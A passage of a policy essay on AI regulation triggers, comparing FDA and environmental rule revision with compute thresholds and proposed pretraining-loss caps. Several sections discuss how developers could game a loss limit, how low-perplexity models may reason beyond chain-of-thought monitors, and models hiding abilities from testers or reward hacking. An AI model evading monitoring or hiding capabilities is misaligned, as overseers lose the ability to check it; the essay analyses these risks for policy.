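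The rule may still have been worth having. Naci and colleagues modelled the benefit to patients on Medicare, the insurance programme for older Americans, of getting 90 cancer treatments early. They estimate that about 179,000 patients gained 76,164 years of life, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals produced 68 percent of the gain, and more than half of the patients took drugs with no proven survival benefit. If the FDA had waited for proof, it would have avoided most of the waste but lost most of the gain, because nobody could have confidently identified those three approvals in advance.

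### The powers Congress added

Congress took thirty years to give the FDA stronger tools. Under a law of December 2022, the agency can set the conditions of a confirmatory trial before it approves a drug. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, these may include enrolment targets, the trial's design and a completion date. Companies must report progress about every 180 days, and the FDA can use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company does not pursue the trial diligently. The agency may also require the trial to be under way before approval, but Pink Sheet's *A Greater Power* points out that the law uses "may", not "must". The USC Schaeffer Center (2025) described the FDA as still implementing the changes, with draft guidance and a new internal council.

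Results since then are mixed. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) reports that the FDA withdrew Zepzelca's accelerated approval for a type of lung cancer on 30 September 2026 because its confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival. The procedure worked, but the drug had been on sale for this use since 2020.

The FDA also orders follow-up studies for drugs outside the accelerated route, and some have gone badly. When it approved Tavneos for rare autoimmune diseases in 2021, over the objections of some of its own experts, it required a long safety study. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, reports that the company had enrolled only 21 of the planned 300 patients by autumn 2025. By then the drug was suspected of causing liver damage, one of the harms the study was meant to examine.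 However, RAPS's *Study* reports a July 2026 analysis that found companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs. These findings are compatible because a study can finish years late and still count as complete.

An unproven indicator permits a product under the drug rule but would restrict one under an AI trigger. A company with an accelerated approval is already selling its drug, so a confirmatory trial can only cost it money or end the sales. A developer restricted by a false trigger would want better evidence quickly so that it could release its model. Developers would therefore probably expose a false trigger faster than drug companies have completed confirmatory trials.

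The drug cases are a better guide to missed triggers. A developer whose model scores below a threshold can release it and, like the drug company, gains little from further tests. Evidence of a missed trigger would therefore probably have to come from a test that the law requires by an enforced deadline.

### How often regulators revise rules on schedule

Both examples are famous, so they are poor evidence of what usually happens. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for ordinary cases, collecting 32 US federal initiatives for revisiting existing rules, mostly on health, safety and the environment. An initiative qualified as "planned adaptation" only if the agency had committed in advance to reconsidering a rule and made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review.

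Only five of the 32 initiatives passed. The researchers excluded more than half because they could not confirm that the initiative had happened or had changed anything important. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that an agency had kept any of them. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered it but did not change the rules. For instance, the road safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where anyone had used them to adjust a rule.

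The survey was informal and covered one country, and the researchers thought a longer search might find more cases. It still supports the hardening argument, which holds that outdated thresholds stay in law. A review clause alone is weak evidence that a review will happen.

The air pollution programme, one of the five, is also the best evidence that a rule can improve its own indicator. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The EPA at first measured all particles suspended in the air, which mostly meant visible smoke. Research then showed that smaller particles were more closely linked to illness, so the agency changed the standard to cover particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress paid for more particle research than the EPA had asked for, and scientists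 designed a ten-year research programme to inform the coming reviews.

The reviews often ran late, and several began only after opponents sued and a court ordered the EPA to proceed. But the agency completed reviews for all six pollutants, relaxing some limits and tightening others. McCray and colleagues doubt that the agency would have changed what it measured as easily without the scheduled reviews. They argue that people have little reason to study a question that a permanent rule has closed. This is close to the claim that tests improve when something depends on them, but it adds the condition that people must expect the rule to be reopened.

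Agencies rarely wanted planned adaptation. Officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. A rule is also harder to enforce if it may soon be loosened, and an agency that changes its mind can look weak. The researchers suspect that companies prefer a bad rule to a changing one, and that campaigners fear companies will outspend them each time a rule is reopened. Where planned adaptation existed, someone outside the agency, usually Congress, had imposed it.

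The idea has since attracted more interest. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation Conference Report* (2018) records a 2016 meeting that discussed it for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine. But this interest does not mean that regulators have adopted the idea, and American presidents since Carter had been ordering reviews of old rules with little result.

### What made revision happen, and what AI lacks

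Funding for assessors mattered a great deal. American scientists used to update the recommended daily intakes of nutrients about every five years. In 1995 they lost their core funding from the National Institutes of Health, and after that reviews took place only when someone found sponsors. The ozone treaty, by contrast, obliges its members to pay for its operation. AI has capable assessors in METR, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, but much of their access depends on agreements with developers, and no AI law guarantees any of them the money to reassess a threshold on a set date. Even an assessor with guaranteed funding can lose staff. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, as it recovered from a mass departure of staff the year before (Bilodeau 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

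In all five programmes that passed the survey, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who changed the rule. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 aircraft, Congress made the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, fully independent of the department that regulates aviation. Authorities have since adopted more than 80 percent of the board's recommendations. Outside evaluators of AI have some of that independence, but developers usually decide what the evaluators may see and publish.

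Fixed review dates are easy to write into law, and some AI laws already include them, but the intervals that suited ozone and air pollution are far too long for AI. At METR's latest doubling rate, time horizons would grow about ten-thousandfold in the four years between the ozone treaty's assessments. A review could instead start after an event, as accident investigations start after a crash. For AI, that event could be the arrival of a much stronger model.

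AI law also lacks a procedure like the one for adjusting the ozone treaty, which is quick, binds every party, and is under no single party's control. Legislators could draft one without any advance in measurement.

The hardest condition to meet is that the thing being measured stays the same. A molecule of CFC-11 was the same in 1992 as in 1987, so each study added to what scientists already knew about it. Human lungs did not change while the EPA learned which particles harm them. Cancer treatment does change quickly. Of the 48 cancer drug approvals that the FDA converted, 30 ended up covering a different use from the original, such as an earlier stage of treatment, which left some of the original questions unanswered. AI models change much faster, and a careful study of one may describe a model that its maker has already replaced, as happened with Anthropic's biology trial.

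The dangers change more slowly than the models. The steps needed to make a known pathogen, and the points where untrained people fail, will not change much from one model release to the next. Researchers could build up knowledge of those steps over years, as they did with CFCs, though they would still have to measure how much each new model helps people carry them out.

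## Substitute measures: training compute and pretraining loss

Trials of how much a model helps a novice can take longer than the time between model releases. Legislators who want a rule in the meantime have turned to proxies, quantities that are easy to measure and tend to rise with capability. A proxy lets them bind developers now and switch to a capability test once a good enough one exists. It also avoids most of the arguments about elicitation and cheating, because it doesn't require testing the finished model's capabilities.

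How accurate a proxy must be depends on what it triggers, since a false trigger does far less harm when it leads to more testing than when it stops training. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute and attached reporting and testing duties to it. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that developers use a different proxy, pretraining loss, to decide when to stop.

### Compute thresholds in law

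Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. For the pretraining of a standard language model, a developer can estimate it in advance:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens takes about 10^26 operations to train.

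| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (rescinded January 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security measures and red-team results to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
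| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 | Broadly the same as California's |

President Biden's order set a temporary threshold of 10^26 operations, to apply until the Commerce Department defined the covered models. The department was then to keep that definition up to date. The White House said in January 2024 that the department was already compelling developers to report. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have kept 10^26 and required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, before the department had finished, so the temporary threshold was the only one that ever applied.

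Under the European threshold, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on factors such as benchmark results, training data and number of users. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within a set period. When the Commission issued guidelines on providers' duties in July 2025, it left the threshold at 10^25.

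In California, only the legislature can change the compute figure in the law. The Department of Technology's first annual recommendations on the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027, so the procedure is still untested. Under the statute, the department is to prefer definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training starts, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first two criteria, while a capability test does badly on the second because a developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. New York also wrote its figure into the statute, and gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

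### Frontier models below the threshold

In 2023, 10^26 training operations was a threshold for future models, but by late 2026 many of the strongest models had been trained with less. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Quite a few took far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post.

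What this means for the law depends on what each statute counts. California adds the operations in the original training run to those in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) or other material modification. A developer therefore can't escape by splitting the work into stages. The European Act counts similar stages and also, according to its recitals, the computation spent on generating synthetic training data. Three invented models show the result:

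| Computation spent on training | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^25 in pretraining and 5 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | Covered, at 1.2 × 10^26 | Covered |
| 3 × 10^25 in pretraining and 1 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning | Not covered, at 4 × 10^25 | Covered |
| 8 × 10^24 in all | Not covered | Covered only if the Commission designates it |

Most of the 2026 Claude models would be in one of the two lower rows. Kaplan's disclosure doesn't show that any of them fell below 10^25, so the European duties may still apply to all of them.

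California's statute classifies companies and models separately. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a single model above 10^26. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that Anthropic has trained at least one, and its revenue is far above $500 million. If so, Anthropic must still keep a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and only those models require a published report at release. Neither requirement applies to a model at 4 × 10^25, even if it is the most capable model on the market. The statute would not apply at all to a rival that had never trained a model above 10^26, whatever its models could do.

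Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, widens the gap. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations to generate training data with a large model and 3 × 10^25 to train a smaller model on it. Under the European method, the total is 1.1 × 10^26. California's definition doesn't mention compute used to generate data, so the company could argue that the total is 3 × 10^25. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

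When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, though he had no example. The models in Kaplan's disclosure show that a developer can reach the frontier while staying under the compute threshold. They come close to being an example, but they aren't small, and a frontier model isn't necessarily dangerous.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict every year, because developers learn to get more capability from each operation. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as in the worked example in Anthropic's scaling policy, a capability that takes 10^26 operations to reach in one year takes about a ninth as many, or 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. To keep covering equally capable models, a legislature would have to lower the threshold roughly tenfold every two years. California could do that fairly easily, because its duties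 are light and the heaviest apply only to companies with large revenues. Lowering the threshold that often would be much harder if developers had to stop when they reached it.

Compute is also hard for a regulator to verify without the company's records. Outsiders usually have to estimate the number of operations from hardware and training time, and Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high.

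### Pretraining loss and the proposal for common limits

Algorithmic efficiency is invisible to a rule that counts operations, but part of it shows up in pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss on a text of N tokens is the average

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is the same quantity in another form, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.91 means a perplexity of about 2.5, roughly the uncertainty of someone choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. At 0.70 the perplexity is about 2. If a developer finds a way to learn more from the same number of operations, its loss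 falls although its compute doesn't change.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November with OpenAI's own figures. He argued that benchmarks soon go out of date, while OpenAI has used perplexity for years and its models have kept gaining new abilities as it fell. The German news report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) gives the main values. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully reason in writing. Models below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. After OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

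Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), a study he helped to supervise, found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their steps down, which would leave such monitors with less to check.

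The proposal has an indicator and an action but no threshold. Pachocki expects surprises in the 0.68 to 0.70 window but does not say that the first limit should be there. He also does not say who would enforce the limit, so in its present form it would be a joint promise by developers rather than a binding trigger.

### The weaknesses Pachocki concedes

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses, one of which is that developers' loss figures aren't comparable. OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, and other companies use different data. The companies' models also divide text into tokens differently, as David Manheim pointed out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower.

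An invented example shows how much this could matter. Two models predict the same 1,000-word text equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. One divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950:

- 1,170 ÷ 1,300 = 0.90 per token
- 1,170 ÷ 1,950 = 0.60 per token

A loss limit of 0.70 per token would stop the second model and not the first, only because they split up words differently. Dividing by the number of words instead gives 1.17 for both. Three OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that the adjustment was not hard and that OpenAI wasn't making a specific proposal. They were right about the arithmetic, but Manheim also had a fair complaint that companies making a good-faith effort at a common rule shouldn't leave their rivals to explain why it needs correcting.

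Perplexity also doesn't show, at any value, whether a model can help to build a weapon or break into a network. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) records. Pachocki bases his case on the expectation that further falls in perplexity will bring new abilities, as earlier ones did. That may be a good reason to prepare, but nobody can use it to decide where to set a limit.

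Pachocki also concedes that loss leaves out what happens after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning has greatly increased what models can do without reducing their perplexity. This is the weakness that Kaplan's counterexample shows most clearly.

Finally, some of any text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so perplexity has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.30, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13 percent of the avoidable loss (0.06 ÷ 0.46). If the floor were 0.60, the same fall would remove 37.5 percent (0.06 ÷ 0.16) and might be a far bigger advance. A rule-maker who wants to set the limit safely short of the dangerous level therefore can't tell how large a buffer 0.05 would be.

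### How fast the loss is falling

METR analysed the figures two days after OpenAI published them. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a breakpoint in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

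At the earlier rate, going from 0.76 to the window between 0.70 and 0.68 would take about 2.7 to 3.6 years. At the later rate, it would take about five to six months, which would give anyone planning a limit hardly enough time to agree on a shared dataset, let alone replace chain-of-thought monitoring.

But the second line depends on a few models from one company over less than a year, and people disagree about what caused the break. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), by a LessWrong user, argues that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. By this account, the company fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research within a few months. If that is right, the fast rate may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's measurement method produced the shape of the graph. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts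 this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report, describes a METR research note of 5 December that tries to explain why OpenAI's loss departs from its trend while two general capability indices stay on theirs. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. The note had less review than METR's usual reports. Whatever the cause, a developer tracking only its loss in 2026 would have seen a sudden change that a developer tracking a capability index would have missed.

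### The limit that stops the weaker model

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets out his figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from an index that Anthropic calculates internally:

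| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss is supposed to mean a stronger model, so a loss limit stops every model whose loss is below it. A limit of 0.89 would stop GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, and allow o3, with a loss of 0.902, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Any limit high enough to stop o3 would also stop GPT-4.5. GPT-4o and o1 score 15.5 points apart, but no limit could sensibly separate them.

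The same thing happened at Anthropic, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Loss puts these models in the wrong order, which is a worse fault than the uneven scale Lewis found in capability measures. A trigger can work without a measure of how far apart two models are, but it does require them to be in the right order.

The history of OpenAI's models suggests that the error can last for years. Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a loss limit of 0.88, that limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 and probably allowed every other OpenAI model up to GPT-5.2, including the reasoning models.

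Someone who favours loss limits could answer that GPT-4.5 was the better starting point, and might have overtaken o3 if OpenAI had given it as much reinforcement learning. Stopping GPT-4.5 would then make some sense, but the loss limit would be a rule about what developers could build next. It wouldn't help a regulator who needs to know whether the model about to be released is dangerous.

Training compute is a better measure than pretraining loss for o1, because the reinforcement learning that separated it from GPT-4o took additional operations, which California would count. Loss is more useful when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, which lowers the loss without adding operations. Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, preferred perplexity to compute for roughly this reason, since much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from greater efficiency.

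Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Ivanov took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and corrected their losses for differences in tokenisation. He then fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on Epoch's capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued with loss held constant (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent).

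Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. The true effect could well be smaller, because these developers had no cap to work around, and under one they would have put more effort into kinds of training it didn't cover. The study weakens one criticism of OpenAI's graph, that loss on code makes recent models look better than they are because developers now train them more heavily on code. Ivanov got nearly the same result with code, web text and a mixture of other data.

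### Gaming and the shift to reinforcement learning

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. They might avoid the limit with almost no effort by changing how they train the model or format the evaluation. This is the familiar distortion problem, though loss would be easier to distort than most measures.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives an extreme example of how a company could evade a limit on how low a model's loss may go. The company trains the model never to produce the letter Z, so the model assigns a probability of zero to the correct token whenever a Z comes up in the test text. Since −log 0 is infinite, one such token makes the average loss infinite, and the model complies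 with any limit while remaining extremely capable.

That trick would be obvious, but Larsen and colleagues expect subtler ones. A company could train the model to predict several tokens at once, or add data that raises its loss on the test text. Some of these changes might have honest purposes, so it would be hard to say what counts as gaming. Auditors would have to read the training code and datasets, and might have to train the model further to bring out an ability the company had hidden, which is the kind of elicitation that people chose a loss-based rule partly to avoid.

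Manheim thinks that perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives, except by deliberate sabotage on a known dataset. That seems right for an honest developer that is optimistic about its results. A quiz score can drop because testers made little effort, whereas loss is a fairly mechanical calculation once everyone has agreed on the text and the method. Manheim's point is much less reassuring when a developer has billions of dollars at stake, which is the situation binding rules are meant for.

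Kaplan also worries that developers who can't lower their loss will have a strong incentive to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. A model trained by reward may learn to earn the reward in ways its trainers didn't want. According to 凤凰网, his evidence comes from Anthropic, which has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns its rewards. Flawed environments seem to have contributed to some recent incidents.

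If this is right, a loss limit could make the remaining progress more dangerous as well as slower. This is untested because nobody has imposed such a limit, and developers were already relying heavily on reinforcement learning without one. A rule could also restrict both stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that developers could also use the time to find better ways to train models.

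Kaplan would keep tracking loss and add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests using these measures alongside Amodei's proposal that a company wait for a period after training a new model before using it to develop stronger AI.

Kaplan's list is closer to the dangers themselves, but it loses much of the convenience of a proxy. Overall capability is hard to measure when tests top out. A model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability from its testers. And Anthropic and METR have already struggled to agree on how much AI is speeding up research, when the estimate was 1.97 and the threshold was 2. Kaplan is probably right about what to measure, but developers already calculate Pachocki's measure every time they pretrain a model.

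### Whether an imperfect cap is worth adopting

Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still favour a cap. They consider a simple version in which developers train no model with lower perplexity than today's models for at least the next few months. They judge it good, but worse than other ways of slowing AI.

They reply that a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every developer's models, which would remove most of the comparison problem. People would probably notice blatant gaming and could amend the standard. The cap would miss gains from reinforcement learning, but it would still slow some progress, and developers could add limits on later stages of training once they had a standard to build on. They also reply that the cap would do harm only if it crowded out a better rule, and they expect the benefit of having any real standard to outweigh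 that risk.

They are much less troubled than Pachocki by the detachment from particular abilities and the unknown floor. Both problems make it hard to decide when a limit should apply, but they think AI development should slow down now, because control of AI systems, security and society's preparations are all inadequate. Much of their argument depends on that judgement. A reader who shares it can accept a cap that stops the wrong model first, because the cap still slows development. The same cap is harder to justify to a reader who wants to restrict only dangerous models, since it relies on a poor indicator and stopping is so severe that errors do a lot of damage.

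Their own main worry is "overhang", meaning progress that researchers have made but not yet used. A cap on loss doesn't stop a company from looking for better training methods. If the cap lasts two years and training efficiency triples each year, the company will be able to get nine times as much from the same computers when it ends, and may soon be almost where it would have been without the pause. A rival or a foreign government could also steal the unused methods and apply them at once. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, makes the same objection and prefers limits on computing power or delays before deployment.

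Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang. A company that moves its computers from research to other work can move them back, and a company that delays deployment builds up abilities it hasn't released. They argue that the delay is worthwhile unless faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time does good. The extra time helps only if people use it, for instance to build the monitoring that Pachocki's milestone requires. Larsen and colleagues would strongly prefer a cap that also restricted research into better pretraining methods, though a regulator would find it far harder to check which ideas a company's researchers were exploring than to check a model's loss on an agreed text.

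They also doubt that a cap on pretraining would work for long by itself. Today's pretrained models may already be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build stronger systems despite the cap.

The plan to adopt a cap and amend it depends heavily on who makes the amendments. Under the ozone treaty, members tightened the limits through a procedure that no single country controlled. Anthropic amended its policy alone, and removed the commitment to pause as the threshold came near. Pachocki's post doesn't provide a procedure for changing the limits or an outsider to judge whether a company has crossed one. Larsen and colleagues give their support only if a reasonable third party does the judging.

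## When waiting pays: errors, learning and delay

Larsen and colleagues would accept a cap that stops some of the wrong models, because they think almost any slowdown is worth having now. Anyone who disagrees has to estimate how many errors a trigger will make and how serious each will be. Rough estimates are enough to work out which actions a poor test can justify and when it makes sense to wait for a better one.

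### The cost of errors

Suppose a law requires developers to test each new frontier model and to take some action if the result reaches the threshold. Compared with having no rule, the trigger is worth having when

p × sensitivity × L > (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C

- p is the chance that a tested model is dangerous, before anyone sees the result.
- Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models that set off the trigger. The others are missed triggers.
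- Specificity is the share of harmless models that don't set it off. The others are false triggers.
- L is the net loss averted when the trigger fires on a dangerous model, meaning the harm that the action prevents minus what the action costs.
- C is the cost of a false trigger, such as delay, needless safeguards and benefits that users lose.

The left side is the average gain per tested model, and the right side is the average loss. The inequality leaves out the cost of testing.

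All the numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Take a weak test with a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8, and let 5 percent of tested models be dangerous. Then 0.03 × L must exceed 0.19 × C, so L must be more than about 6.3 times C. With a better test, at 0.9 and 0.95, the ratio falls to about 1.1. The share of dangerous models matters about as much as the quality of the test:

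| Share of tested models that are dangerous | L ÷ C needed with the weak test | L ÷ C needed with the better test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 33 | 5.5 |
| 5 percent | 6.3 | 1.1 |
| 20 percent | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Both L and C depend on the action. Suppose that a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm on average. A month of extra testing costs $20 million and prevents 1 percent of the harm, while a ban on release costs $20 billion in lost benefits and prevents 90 percent. With 5 percent of models dangerous, the trigger has these values:

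| Action | L ÷ C | Average value per tested model, weak test | Average value per tested model, better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month of extra testing | 49 | $26 million gain | $43 million gain |
| A ban on release | 3.5 | $1.7 billion loss | $2.2 billion gain |

A poor test can therefore justify an action that imposes a small burden, but not one that imposes a large burden. Better measurement is far more valuable to people who want the more burdensome action, so they have the strongest reason to wait for it.

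If the law required the cheap action, a month of extra testing, for every model, the average gain would be $30 million. Requiring it only when the weak test triggers it would gain $26 million, because that test misses four in ten dangerous models. At these error rates, a legislature should apply an action to every model when L is more than 38 times C, and to none when L is less than 6.3 times C. It should use the test result to decide only when the ratio is between those two values. The better test widens that range to between 1.1 and about 180.

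This helps explain why some people in the debate care so little about the quality of tests. If a dangerous model would do $1 trillion of harm instead of $100 billion, the ratio for a ban would rise to 44, and banning every model would beat relying on the weak test. The test's faults will not change the mind of someone who thinks the harm is that large, or of someone who thinks almost no models are dangerous and would reject a ban even with the better test.

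Error rates can also change after a law is adopted. If developers learn to game the weak test and its sensitivity halves to 0.3, the ratio needed doubles to 12.7. The trigger could also create false security, as Newsom worried. With the weak test, 2 percent of all models are dangerous and pass, and any extra harm caused by people trusting those passes counts against the trigger.

### What waiting can buy

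Besides adopting or rejecting a trigger now, a legislature can decide later. Keeping that choice open has a benefit that economists call option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result that year. In the standard example, officials must decide whether to build on a natural area. They can still build if they wait, but if they build now and later learn that the area was worth more untouched, they can't restore it. Waiting is valuable only if they might learn something in the meantime that would change their decision.

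Suppose adopting a trigger costs an unrecoverable $10 billion. There is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real, and if it is, the trigger prevents $30 billion of harm. Adopting it now is worth 0.5 × 30 − 10 = $5 billion on average. If the legislature waits a year, learns whether the danger is real and adopts the trigger only if it is, the average value is 0.5 × (30 − 10) = $10 billion. Waiting is therefore better than adopting the trigger now, although adopting it now is better than never doing so.

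That calculation assumes that no harm happens during the year and that the year's research settles the question. Without those assumptions, waiting pays when

r × (1 − q) × K > q × h

Here q is the chance that the danger is real, K is the unrecoverable cost, h is the harm done during the wait if the danger is real, and r is the chance that the research gives an answer. In the example, if the research is certain to give an answer, waiting is worthwhile as long as the harm during the year is below $10 billion. If the chance of an answer is 30 percent, the limit falls to $3 billion. Anthropic's trial of biological risk suggests that r can be low, although advocates of waiting tend to assume it is high. The trial was still inconclusive more than nine months after the company activated its safeguards.

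Robert Pindyck, in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000), pointed out that environmental policy involves two kinds of irreversibility. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But some pollution stays in the environment for good, which is a reason to act early.

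The same is true of AI. Repealing a rule can't recover the money spent on secure buildings and compliance staff, or the months that a harmless model was held back, and these losses grow each year if the rule is hard to repeal. But a developer can't recall published or stolen model weights, and nobody can undo an epidemic. The balance depends on the action and the danger. A short delay before release wastes little if it proves unnecessary, so option value is a weak argument for postponing a rule that requires one. An unnecessary permanent ban on a class of research wastes much more, because teams break up and investors leave.

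### Where the knowledge comes from

Economists have disagreed about r in a related debate, on how fast society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that knowledge comes with time, whatever anybody does. In their model economy, industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but might bring a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries can't switch back. Each year without one makes people more confident that it will never come:

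rate of change of μ = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

Here μ is the probability of a disaster given what is known now, and λ is the rate at which one would arrive if it is coming. Society should adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage, and speed up adoption as μ falls.

Their illustration starts with a 20 percent chance of a disaster that would arrive after 20 years on average and do damage of one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

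On those numbers, learning is also very slow. Two years without a disaster reduce its probability from 20 percent to about 18.4 percent, which would hardly change a legislator's vote. Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. They note that early adoption might teach people how to use the technology safely, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

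Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms come to light only when people use AI. The model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and damage d, which is larger than b, if AI is harmful. The more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely the regulator is to notice the harm before the second.

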